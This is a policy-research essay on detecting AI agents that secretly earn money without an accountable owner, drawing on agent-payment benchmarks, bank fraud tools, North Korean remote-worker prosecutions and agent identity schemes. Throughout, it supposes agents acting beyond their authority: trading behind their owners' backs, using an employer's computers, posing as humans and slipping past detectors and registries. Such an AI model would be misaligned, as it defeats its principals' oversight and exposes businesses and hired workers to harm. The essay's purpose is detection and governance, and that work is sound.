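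None of these agents was disobeying anyone. But investigators also look for duplicate payments and payments above the list price as signs that two parties are using false invoices to move money. A detector that treated wasteful payments as suspicious would flag many honest owners whose agents were careless, and would miss a disguised agent that spent sensibly.

How careless an agent is depends heavily on its model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Three of the 12 models made no payment or budget errors. If a large firm switched its agents to another model, its pattern of payments could change suddenly without any wrongdoing.

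The error rates are probably higher than in ordinary trade, because the researchers designed many of the tasks to tempt agents into mistakes. Each model attempted each task only once, and BlockRun, the company behind the test, sells access to models. Even so, the models differed so much that a baseline averaged across them would not describe any of them well.

The benchmark also shows that the x402 ledger may capture very little of an agent's spending. On a separate set of research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.20 on inference. An observer who saw only its data purchases would see about 0.3% of the total.

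### Banks and their human customers

Banks have watched for unusual payments much longer than anyone has studied x402, and they know their customers' names. But their tools were built on the assumption that the customer is a person.

Fraud systems commonly look for signs of automation. In Banker & Tradesman's *AI Agent Shoppers Challenge Lenders’ Fraud-Fighting Tools, Experts Say*, Sheryl Shinn, chief information officer of Hometown Financial Group, describes software that examines a customer's typing rhythm and mouse movements and blocks the transaction if it classifies the customer as a bot. This rule was sensible when bots mostly belonged to criminals, but it now also blocks customers who have asked an agent to shop for them.

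Limits on the size and number of payments have a similar weakness. Hodge points out that x402 payments fall below almost every value limit but exceed almost every frequency limit. A bank that kept its old frequency limit would constantly flag honest agents. Raising the limit enough to let them through would defeat most of its purpose.

Companies that sell anti-fraud tools have begun to offer agent detection, and most public information about how banks are coping with agents comes from these companies. One of them, BioCatch, collects more than 3,000 data points from each customer's use of a banking website or app. According to The Paypers' *BioCatch launches AiRE to detect AI agents*, close to half of the agent activity BioCatch detected occurred during account opening.

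That is a useful moment to detect an agent, because it is when a bank must establish who its new customer is, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). But the figure does not measure how many of those agents were malicious, since many people would gladly have an agent fill in long forms for them.

Feedzai, a competitor, tries to distinguish between people, authorised agents and fraudsters. Its chief product officer says in Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention* that personal and malicious agents "can look very similar". The company reports that banks using its technology caught 44% more fraud in their riskiest sessions with no increase in false positives. If this holds up, it is a real improvement in protecting against the use of stolen accounts.

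These tools would help much less against disguised acquisition, because they mainly check whether an agent is authorized to use the account. An agent that a company had trusted with its bank login would pass, even if it was selling services without the company's knowledge. The account owner would have to notice the unexplained income, or the bank would have to ask about it.

Responsibility is unclear even when an agent has an owner. In September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for agent commerce. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their warning that liability is unclear when things go wrong and that the process for settling disputes leaves out some of the parties involved. As long as ordinary purchases have these problems, a payment that nobody takes responsibility for is not very unusual.

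Banks have a large advantage over anyone studying x402 because they can compare an account's income with the business its owner described, and they can telephone the owner. The x402 ledger doesn't identify who is paying or being paid, but it covers every payment, whereas a bank sees only its own customers. If an agent earned stablecoins through x402 and paid for servers through a bank, the ledger would show only the earnings and the bank would see only the server payments.

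### What a usable baseline would record

Kate Walton of J.P. Morgan Payments told Banker & Tradesman that banks must now learn to identify abnormal agent behaviour. That requires a baseline of normal behaviour, and the x402 studies suggest what banks would have to record to build one.

Sellers need their own baseline, covering how an honest selling agent finds work, sets prices and handles refunds. The records should also include the model behind each agent and the date, since behaviour differs between models and changed a great deal within a few months of 2026. Proof of delivery would also help. Ling and colleagues suggest having someone confirm, outside the blockchain, that the seller supplied what the customer paid for.

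The same record should cover an agent's income and its spending, including spending on compute, so that an investigator can trace profit as well as payments. In an ordinary business, profit eventually reaches an owner who can explain where it came from and who pays tax on it, whereas in disguised acquisition it stays with the agent or buys more computing power. Where the profit goes comes closer to distinguishing disguised acquisition than the timing or size of payments does, but it isn't proof, since many honest new firms also reinvest everything they earn.

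The most important entry would be the name of whoever authorised the agent to trade. Public registries of agents exist, but Hodge notes that registration is voluntary, most participants do not register, and nobody verifies claims of ownership.

Finally, somebody has to check the baseline against agents that are known to be honest. Ling and colleagues had no list of such agents, so they could prove that some payments were fictitious but not that any were genuine. A bank or payment company could build a list by asking businesses that openly run selling agents for access to their records.

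The list would have to be long. If a detector flags none of *n* randomly chosen honest accounts, a tester can be about 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below 3/*n*. On x402, 249 catalogued sellers had earned at least $10. Even if all of them were honest and a detector flagged none, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.2%, slightly worse than the rate that produced 9,999 false alarms on the imaginary platform with a million accounts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about half the flags on that platform would be right. To show that a detector's rate was below that, a tester would need around 30,000 honest sellers, with none of them flagged.

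## North Korean remote workers as a human precedent

Nobody has yet built a baseline for honest selling agents, but covert earning through ordinary work is well documented in humans. For years, North Korean programmers have taken remote jobs with foreign companies under other people's names. They write software and give most of their pay to their government, which spends some of it on nuclear weapons and missiles. UN resolutions from 2017 forbid other countries from letting North Koreans earn money on their territory.

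The workers have a principal, the North Korean state, so their case is closer to that of a criminal who runs an agent behind a false name than to disguised acquisition in the strict sense. But their employers, much like the customers of a disguised agent, generally got the work they paid for and did not know who was behind it.

### What the scheme earns

Most of the official estimates come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments that began monitoring the UN sanctions on North Korea in 2024, after a Russian veto ended the UN's panel of experts. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the team, estimates that North Korea's IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The US Treasury's figure for 2024, which the law firm Baker McKenzie cites, is nearly $800 million.

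The team's next report on the subject, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), puts the 2025 earnings of all North Korean labourers abroad, including those in factories and on building sites, at $450 million to $800 million. IT workers earned most of that, according to a Voice of America article by 조, *북한 해외 노동 고용 최대 10만1천 명, 책임 물어야*.

The number of workers is even less certain. The monitoring team estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers were abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 were inside North Korea. In 2023, the UN panel estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. Some workers went home between the two estimates, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

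The income and the headcount are also hard to reconcile. The team puts average pay at $10,000 a month, so 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn $174 million to $384 million a year. Earning $800 million at that rate would take nearly 6,700 workers. The team calls its headcount conservative, and a few workers earn up to $100,000 a month, so the true income could be well above $384 million. Still, 11 governments with intelligence services have studied the scheme for years without establishing its size, so a better estimate for disguised AI agents is unlikely any time soon.

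### The helpers in the United States

US prosecutors have pursued the scheme mostly through people who helped it from inside the country. Many of these helpers ran "laptop farms", homes where they kept computers that companies had issued to remote employees. The employees were abroad and used the computers over the internet.

The best-known helper is Christina Chapman of Arizona. Agents searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Prosecutors charged her in 2024. A judge sentenced her in July 2025 and ordered her to pay $176,850, which Fortune (2025) reports was the amount she had charged the North Koreans for her help.

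In April 2026 a Boston court sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, for a similar scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) reports that the two set up companies that had no staff or business and received the workers' pay from employers.

| | Chapman | Wang and Wang |
|---|---|---|
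| Companies that hired the workers | 311 | More than 100 |
| Stolen identities | 68 | At least 80 |
| Income from the scheme | More than $17 million | More than $5 million |
| Average income per company | About $55,000 | About $50,000 |
| Helpers' pay | $176,850 | Nearly $700,000, shared with other helpers |
| Prison sentences | 102 months | 108 and 92 months |

On 13 October 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026) reported charges against 14 people, two arrests, the seizure of about 187 devices and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. More than 70 US companies were affected.

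### Why employers did not notice

The work seems to have been good enough for clients. US officials describe the workers as highly skilled, and the monitoring team lists British projects ranging from ordinary websites to blockchain and AI software. One group based in Laos earned more than $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024, which would have been difficult if clients had kept rejecting its work. This evidence is indirect, because prosecutors focus on the identities used and the money earned and have little reason to assess the code.

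The pay was also unremarkable, averaging $50,000 or $55,000 per company, which is less than many American programmers earn in a year. An employer that pays a programmer's salary and gets working software has little reason to investigate.

The companies in the Wang case reported at least $3 million in losses from legal fees, network repairs and related damage, much of which was the cost of discovering the scheme. The scheme also did direct harm. One worker gained access to a defence contractor's export-controlled data, and the people whose identities were stolen had wages reported to the tax authorities in their names. If an AI agent invented a name instead, there would be no identity-theft victim to notice and report the false wages.

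Most importantly, each company that hired one of Chapman's workers saw only one new employee with one laptop at an address in Arizona. It had no way of knowing that about 300 other companies had done business with the same household.

Companies also relied on one another's checks. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told CNN that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for these workers and claim to have checked their backgrounds (Lyngaas, 2026, *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*). An employer that accepts the agency's word may think a worker has been checked twice when there has been only one check.

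### What exposed the scheme

Most of the clues were connections between records that looked normal separately. Ninety employers' laptops in one living room are suspicious, and so is a bank account that receives wages in dozens of people's names. An employer can't see either pattern, but a delivery company might notice the laptops and a bank might notice the wages.

Voice of America's Dari service reports that the warning signs in a joint alert from July 2026 include several accounts that share an internet address and an applicant whose name does not match the bank account. A freelance marketplace can look for the first sign by comparing accounts in its own records, but the second requires somebody to compare an employer's records with a bank's.

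Pooling delivery addresses is much better at catching large operations than small ones, because far more companies must take part to catch a small one. Suppose 100 companies have each posted a laptop to the same house, and 3% of all companies enter their delivery addresses in a common database. There is about an 80% chance that at least two of the 100 take part and the address appears more than once. If only five companies had posted laptops there, about half of all companies would have to take part to give the same chance. Two matches would also be weak evidence, because many couples both work from home.

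Sharing has nevertheless worked. An FBI official said close coordination with private companies was central to the October 2026 operation. The monitoring team's 2025 report drew on information from the freelance marketplace Upwork, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis and several security firms. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) reports that Argentina, Pakistan, Vietnam and Laos all took action after the monitoring team's report came out. Argentina froze assets and began investigating a woman suspected of laundering the workers' earnings through payment accounts. Companies may be less willing to share records about anonymous AI agents, since there are no sanctions to enforce and no hostile government to name.

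Investigators also depend on tips and mistakes. The State Department has offered up to $5 million for information about other people suspected of raising money for North Korea. Evidence of one campaign came to light because somebody accidentally left false CVs and interview scripts on a public GitHub account.

Payment companies have done some of the most direct damage, though closing accounts has not stopped the money. The monitoring team reports that Western payment platforms closed workers' accounts, which delayed or blocked their wages, and thinks the workers are probably turning to cryptocurrency as a result. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accused of laundering about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean front company.

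### What the known cases hide

The Chapman and Wang schemes together brought in about $22 million over several years. Even if the workers had earned all of it in 2024, it would be only 3% to 6% of the estimated income for that year. There have been other prosecutions, but these two were large, so most of the money probably came from jobs that no court has examined.

Those jobs may look quite different. A house full of laptops is easier to find than a helper who looks after a single laptop, and a freelancer who uses their own computer needs no laptop farm. The translation agent would be much more like that freelancer than like Chapman's workers. Shared addresses may seem like such a strong clue partly because schemes without them rarely reach court.

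Workers who stay quiet are also less likely to be documented. The security company Mandiant told the monitoring team that since late October 2024, recently fired workers had been making more threats to release their former employers' data. An employer will investigate such a threat, but has little reason to investigate a programmer who resigns. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) points out that IT workers who commit financial crimes do not necessarily have the same aims or technical skills as the state's hacking units. The closest parallel to disguised acquisition is a worker who only collects a wage, and investigators are most likely to miss workers of this kind.

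Strict vetting does not guarantee detection. In July 2026 the FBI found a North Korean who had been working for a US federal agency. FBI official Todd Hemmen called the case "a little bit baffling", according to International Business Times UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*. The worker may have got the job through a contractor, where checks can be looser.

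A group of employers could estimate how common disguised North Korean workers are, including those never detected, by meeting a random sample of their remote workers in person. This would be expensive and would probably catch few people, but the estimate would not depend on how careless the disguised workers had been.

### How an AI agent would compare

The workers already use AI. IANS's *South Korea, US, nine other countries issue joint alert* (2026) reports that the alert mentions "the integration of AI" among the methods they use to hide their identities and expand their activities. Hemmen said the FBI sees AI use "from application to employment". In these accounts, a person still holds the job and uses AI as a tool.

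The monitoring team describes one North Korean who operated at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States in late 2024. Copies of an autonomous agent could run thousands, although tests on freelance projects make it doubtful that they could do the work for now. Each identity would also need somewhere to receive money, and some jobs would require a laptop and a postal address. To add identities, the agent would therefore have to find more helpers or reuse the same ones, and reuse creates the kind of connection that exposed Chapman.

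AI agents need no salary, but this gives them little cost advantage over some North Korean workers, who keep as little as 5% to 10% of what they earn, according to the monitoring team. Running an agent around the clock at $1 an hour costs about $730 a month, or 7% of the $10,000 a month that the average worker brings in.

North Korea can protect its people in a way an agent could not protect itself. Eight people charged alongside the Wangs were still at large outside the United States when the two men went to prison, according to The Korea Herald's *US jails men over IT worker ploy funding North Korea weapons*. One government gave China details of four groups of workers there in 2024, and China has not indicated that it acted on the information. An agent on rented servers has no country to shelter it, and its host can shut it down without an extradition.

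People are harder to control than copies of an AI agent. North Korea's security ministry tries to prevent defections, and team leaders check whether workers meet their earnings targets. A worker who escapes can tell investigators how the scheme operates. Copies of an agent would presumably not defect or respond to a $5 million reward, so any inside information would have to come from the humans who helped them.

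Shared habits of phrasing and pricing might also reveal copies, although honest agents running on the same model would have many of the same habits. These similarities would be much stronger evidence if the accounts also sent their earnings to the same place.

For defenders, the most useful part of the comparison is probably that the North Korean scheme depends on people. An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that even the North Korean government cannot succeed without willing US citizens. The FBI also warns that some helpers do not know what they are helping with. An AI agent with no state behind it would also need people or companies to hold its accounts, at least to deal with banks and ordinary employers. It might need fewer of these helpers if it were paid in cryptocurrency and rented servers from a company that accepted cryptocurrency.

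### When an AI agent hires people

AI agents can look for human help on the open market through RentAHuman, a website where they can post paid tasks such as taking photographs, delivering packages or attending meetings. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers the site a prototype and notes that some users call it a scam, but argues that it shows agents can hire people.

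People who take these jobs may not know whether a human or an AI agent hired them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found that 300 of the 303 RentAHuman postings it examined listed the employer as "human", including every posting submitted through the site's interfaces for software. The paper recommends that the platform require employers to disclose whether they are human or automated, warn workers about risky types of tasks, and stop employers from closing a task without either paying or formally rejecting the worker.

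Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks who would be liable if an AI agent hired people to carry out parts of a crime. English law has a doctrine of innocent agency for people who unknowingly take part in a crime. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife. If an AI agent did the planning, the law could not convict it as the court convicted Saunders, because the law treats the agent as software that cannot form an intention.

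Krook considers five scenarios, including an agent that breaks the law without its user's knowledge, a user who deliberately orders a crime, and a user whom nobody can identify. For each one, he assesses the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker, which makes 20 combinations. Only the user who deliberately orders a crime is clearly liable. Liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten of the other combinations, and there is none in the remaining nine.

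This tally makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Five of the nine combinations without liability concern the agent itself, which current law cannot hold responsible in any scenario. Of the fifteen combinations involving people and companies, one carries clear liability, ten depend on the facts and four carry no liability. The most troubling scenario for disguised acquisition is one in which the user cannot be identified. Krook points out that the hired worker would then be the only identifiable human, and that the police might have a strong incentive to find a way to hold that person responsible.

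Investigators might gain more from questioning the worker, who would have the agent's messages and a record of how it paid. A worker who collects post or registers a company for an unknown client may be doing nothing illegal. Chapman went to prison because she knowingly took part in fraud, identity theft and money laundering, but an agent that sold honest translations might not need any of those crimes.

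Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent. Users and hired workers would be liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. He rejects punishing the agents themselves, because a user could replace a punished copy with a new one, and punishing the whole model would penalise copies that had done nothing wrong.

Strict liability would give people a reason to ask who is hiring them before they lend an address or an account. But it would be unfair on a site where almost every employer claims to be human and workers have no way to check. Platforms would first have to tell workers whether an agent was hiring them and who was responsible for the agent.

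## Identity schemes that tie an AI agent to someone answerable

Workers on RentAHuman usually cannot tell whether an AI agent has hired them, let alone who would answer for it. Several groups are building identity schemes that would give this information to workers, shops, banks and marketplaces. These schemes could make it much harder for an agent with no principal to open accounts and trade. But most cover only agents that somebody has chosen to register, and a disguised agent has a reason to stay unregistered.

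### What a scheme has to establish

If the agent that sells translations applied for a seller's account on a marketplace that checks agents, the marketplace would need a lasting identifier for the agent, so that a complaint in March still counts against it in June. It would also need the name of a principal who answers for the agent, a statement of what that principal has authorised, and a contact who can suspend the agent.

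Each of these pieces is weak without the others. An identifier that isn't linked to a principal doesn't show who is answerable for the agent. If the marketplace knows the principal but not the limits of the agent's authority, it will assume that the principal approved the translation business. If nobody can suspend the agent, it can keep trading elsewhere after the marketplace closes its account.

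Even honest agents can have more than one principal. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review, describes the legal scholar Lior's proposal that an agent's developer and the company that deploys it could be jointly liable for harm. The review also notes that identifying the principal is crucial to deciding who is liable. To expose disguised acquisition, an identity scheme needs to identify somebody who knows what the agent is supposed to be doing, and that will more often be the deployer than the developer.

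### From agent IDs to "know your agent"

*Visibility into AI Agents*, an early paper, considered identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) then worked out what an identifier might contain. Its ID belongs to an "instance", roughly one running copy of a system with one user, because two copies of the same model can have different instructions and an attacker may hijack only one of them. The ID combines a unique string with information such as safety documents, past incidents, and links to any instance that created this one or that this one created.

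Those links would help when an agent copies itself. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies to make scam calls. Investigators start from the ID of any sub-agent and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably do the same with internet address records, though more slowly.

Digital signatures and encryption can stop people from altering an ID, forging one, or attaching a real one to the wrong agent, but they don't ensure that the information in it is true. For example, according to the paper, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the model's safety document.

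The 2024 paper recommends requiring IDs only where agents could do a lot of damage, such as when they make large payments or use services that let them contact people, including marketplaces for online work. Agents without IDs would keep some access, but services could limit how much they do. A tight limit might be as bad as a ban for an agent that must earn $168 a week to keep running.

The proposal works best when a company runs the agent, because the company can attach an ID to every copy. Nobody does this for a person who runs an open model on a rented machine. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that would issue IDs automatically, as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. That would help honest people who run their own agents, but a disguised agent wouldn't have to ask for one.

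*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then tying it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to licence plates. Binding would let a customer seek compensation and would provide evidence that an agent had signed a contract on somebody's behalf.

By 2026 the idea had a commercial name, "know your agent" (KYA), modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* summarises a version that establishes who and what the agent is, confirms what it may do, keeps it accountable for each action and monitors it continuously. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides KYA into five checks.

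| Check | What a firm would need to know |
|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it |
| Capability | Which model and tools it uses, and what it can do with them |
| Authority | What it may do, how much it may spend and with whom it may deal |
| Provenance | Which instruction, data and tools led to a particular action |
| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, dispute what it did or put it right |

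Gong stresses that being able to do something is different from having permission to do it. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, add that permission should be revocable at any time based on the agent's behaviour, because this can change after approval.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, divides responsibility between two parties. The deployer proves its legal identity when it launches the agent, and the platform that carries the agent's payments monitors them for money laundering. The agent is treated as an automated process with no duties of its own. This is practical because regulators already know how to supervise and fine companies.

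It would do little, however, to stop an agent that a company had properly deployed from later going into business for itself. The platform would see a verified company receiving money from customers. Gong's authority check could reveal the problem if the agent's recorded purpose was to answer support emails. If the recorded purpose was "run our online sales", selling translations might seem to fall within it.

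### Asking the principal

A verified contact would also let a platform ask the principal directly about an account's activity. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 10,094 of a platform's million accounts, and only 95 of those flagged were disguised. The platform could send each flagged account's principal a list of recent sales and ask whether the principal had authorised them.

Suppose 95% of the honest principals confirm within a week, and nobody confirms the disguised accounts. That leaves about 500 honest accounts and 95 disguised ones, so 16% of the remaining flags are correct, up from 0.94%. If 99% of the honest principals confirm, the share rises to 49%. These rates are invented, but a question disrupts an honest business far less than a frozen account does.

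The question has to reach a person by a route the agent does not manage, since many people now let agents handle their email. Asking also fails if the owner says yes without reading the list, as some will, particularly when the revenue goes into their own account.

### Card networks and official standards

The largest working schemes belong to the card networks. The essay *Know Your Agent* recounts that Visa unveiled its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a list of recognised agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them a digital token to use in place of the customer's card number.

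Both programmes are now in use. They were designed for shopping, so they mainly help a shop distinguish a customer's assistant from a malicious bot. An agent that sells translations would not have to join either one. A disguised agent could try to check out as an ordinary shopper, but it would still need a card, and the issuing bank would have a customer's name.

Official standards are less advanced. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents in February 2026. Built In's *Why We Need 'Know Your Agent' Standards Now*, an opinion piece, credits NIST with the basic elements of a KYA framework: verifiable identities, managed credentials, minimal access rights, tamper-proof audit trails and protection against malicious instructions. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, and the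 piece presents the framework as something to follow in the absence of federal regulation.

The Internet-Draft *draft-drake-agent-identity-registry-03* proposes linked registries that would tie each agent's identity to a piece of hardware. This would make it expensive to create many identities, though an agent on rented servers has no device of its own. Internet-Drafts are working papers that anyone can submit, and they have no standing as standards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* page reports that, in a 2026 memo, workshop participants were still calling for standardised agent IDs and registries.

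*AI Identity* (2026) reviews the standards as of early that year and warns that some may already have been replaced because the field is changing so fast. No general rule currently requires an agent to follow any of them.

### An open registry with few working agents

ERC-8004, also called EIP-8004, is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains that launched on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and nobody checks. Whoever registers one receives a digital token that points to a file about the agent. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, the file contains a name, a description, an image and the addresses where others can reach the agent, but it has no required field for a legal owner.

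Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities across 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, 62% of them on BNB Smart Chain. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)*, gives a much higher total of 1,172,447. Growth does not explain all the differences between counts, because Jin and colleagues found fewer identities on Ethereum and Base in August than *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* had found in May.

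The May data covered 173,473 registrations on three blockchains. The researchers scored each one on how complete its file was and whether the owner had done anything with it after setting it up.

| Type | File | Later activity by the owner | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Missing or poor | No | 49.5% | 85,900 |
| Inert template | Fairly complete | No | 47.0% | 81,500 |
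| Thin but active | Missing or poor | Yes | 2.6% | 4,500 |
| Genuine | Fairly complete | Yes | 0.9% | 1,600 |

"Genuine" here means only that the file looked complete and someone had later updated it. The researchers did not verify who owned these agents, so a disguised agent that kept its file up to date could have counted as genuine. The test may also have missed honest agents that worked well and needed no updates.

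Many of the bulk registrations have innocent explanations. A platform called Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so the address that registered an agent often does not belong to the person running it. In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) also found that ownership was highly concentrated and that few agents had much evidence of real operation.

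An agent's identifier is permanent, but it can change owners. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) lists transferable identity as a feature of ERC-8004, so a customer who sees a long, clean record may be dealing with somebody who acquired it last week. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes protocol identity, which is the entry on the blockchain, from economic identity, which concerns who is really taking part in the market. ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity.

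Customer ratings do not solve this problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found signs of coordination among 90.6% of the reviewers on Base. In one case, an operator funded 80 wallets that each gave top marks to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets were never used again. With the suspicious ratings removed, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had none left. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but these were not yet running on any of the three blockchains in May.

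*Web3 x AI Agents* argues that an entry means only as much as it costs to create. A registration fee of $10, for example, would deter mass registration, since 10,000 empty identities would cost $100,000. But a disguised agent needs only one identity, and $10 is about 6% of the cost of running the agent for a week at MiniMax's rate. The fee also wouldn't reveal who was behind the agent.

Verification is harder to arrange. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that schemes for proving someone is a unique human rely on bodies or social ties, which agents lack, and that copying an agent costs almost nothing. It suggests collateral, statements from operators or technical fingerprints of models, but says no current standard can guarantee that two agents are separate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a verified human principal and letting others see when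 several agents share one. Under that rule, the 80 wallets on Base would have counted as one reviewer.

### Dean Ball's case for agents without owners

Both verification schemes assume that every agent has somebody behind it. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks some agents will soon have nobody behind them. He considers the kind of self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues describe inevitable, partly because people with money have told him they plan to release such agents.

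Ball opposes a general ban on ownerless agents, which he thinks would push them out of lawful work and into crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He would instead give every agent a lasting identifier, like a Social Security number. Most identifiers would lead to a human user. Ownerless agents would have their own identifiers and could trade if they obeyed the law. Those that committed crimes would lose access to legitimate business, and the authorities would freeze their assets.

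He would keep some activities off limits to ownerless agents. For example, they could not buy houses by default, and only an agent with a responsible human might be allowed to operate a bulldozer.

The incentive works only if an agent has something to lose, such as savings and regular customers. It doesn't work on an agent that can discard a blacklisted identifier and get another, and ERC-8004 shows how many identifiers people will create when they are cheap. Ball considers tying the identifier to the model or model family, so that crimes by one ownerless agent could lead to a ban on all ownerless copies of that model. He thinks this would encourage AI systems that do research to make their successors well behaved, although he says the threshold for a ban would have to be much higher than a single crime.

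Krook's objection to punishing a whole model applies here. Collective punishment would also undermine Ball's argument. He fears that a general ban would give agents a reason to turn to crime, and innocent copies that lost their lawful work would have the same reason.

An agent already hiding from its owner would probably gain little from registering, because the owner would learn that it was in business and could shut it down. Ball's offer would appeal mainly to agents that people had released openly. It could still help investigators, because once ownerless agents had a lawful way to register, there would be fewer innocent reasons for an agent to trade without an identifier.

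### The case for always requiring a principal

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach. In the legal system it proposes, every obligation belongs to a legal person, such as a human or a company, and an agent that acts only for itself cannot register. If a registered agent later loses its principal, its credentials expire or it misses a required check-in. Every service in the system then refuses to deal with it. The paper leaves open whether the law should one day recognise such agents as persons.

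Putting expiry dates on credentials would help with an agent whose owner has forgotten about it. If a human had to renew the credentials every 90 days, the agent could trade for at most 90 days after the last renewal. Honest businesses would sometimes be interrupted when people forgot to renew, as already happens with website certificates. As with the question to the principal, the renewal would have to come from a person, not the agent.

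*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that human accountability will solve only a small share of the problems. It calls the usual link to a human "thin" identity. It proposes that the law also develop "thick" identity, which would pick out individual agents with stable goals so that courts could hold the agents themselves liable, alongside or instead of their principals. This would be useful when no principal can be found and the agent has money to seize. However, it would be difficult to decide where one agent ends and another begins if copies shared a memory or a wallet.

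*Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes another proposal, which would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons. These "Law-Following AIs" would refuse illegal orders even from their principals. That could prevent some crimes, but selling translations is legal. An agent trained only to obey the law might see nothing wrong with secretly using its employer's computers to do it, unless it also understood that it had no authority to use them that way.

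The two sides disagree most sharply about compute. An ownerless agent has to rent servers to keep running, so anyone who wants such agents to operate lawfully must let cloud companies sell to them. Ball would ban anonymous accounts with large amounts of computing power, but an ownerless agent with a registered identifier would not be anonymous. Under the system in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a participating cloud company would still refuse to serve that agent.

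Requiring a principal seems the better rule for now. A cloud company can ask who answers for an account much more easily than it can judge whether an agent with no owner is law-abiding. Few ownerless agents can support themselves, so the rule would exclude little honest trade. Ball's argument would be stronger if many ownerless agents appeared despite the rule, because many of them would have no lawful income.

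### Privacy and anonymity

A scheme that makes agents traceable also makes their users traceable. An agent that books somebody's travel, orders their medicine and answers their messages leaves a detailed record of their life under one identifier. Chan and colleagues (2024) compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. Even if the identifier contains no name, the times and details of the agent's activities could reveal who the user is. A government could also force an AI company to hand over the list linking identifiers to users.

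The paper also describes a risk that companies would use the information to rank people. A service might refuse innocent users because their agents resembled those of past fraudsters. And if others relied too heavily on IDs, someone whose agent's ID had been stolen could be accused of wrongdoing and lack the expertise to disprove it.

In a 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues stress that an identity can be linked to an agent without being published. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or an agent could prove that a real person is responsible without disclosing who. Ball also wants people to be able to speak anonymously online, and would require identification only for activities such as opening large cloud accounts and ordering synthetic DNA.

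These protections make disguised agents harder to find because they hide the kind of connection that exposed the North Korean workers. If each marketplace learned only that a real person was behind an agent, none could tell that the same person was behind 300 others. A single identifier used everywhere would reveal the connection, but it would also let companies track every honest user across services.

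A reasonable compromise might be to give an agent a different identifier on each service and let an intermediary compare them only when there is evidence of wrongdoing. But investigators would then need some other clue before they could look for connections, and an agent that delivered good work might never provide one.

### Agents that pose as people

An agent can avoid all these checks by not saying that it is an agent. The translator could open its seller account as a human freelancer, and the marketplace would have no reason to ask for an agent's ID.

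In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested that services could restrict anyone who failed a test for being human and did not present an agent's ID. They called such tests an interim measure because AI systems were already getting better at passing them. A marketplace that wanted a more durable safeguard would have to verify its human sellers too, by checking their documents or meeting them.

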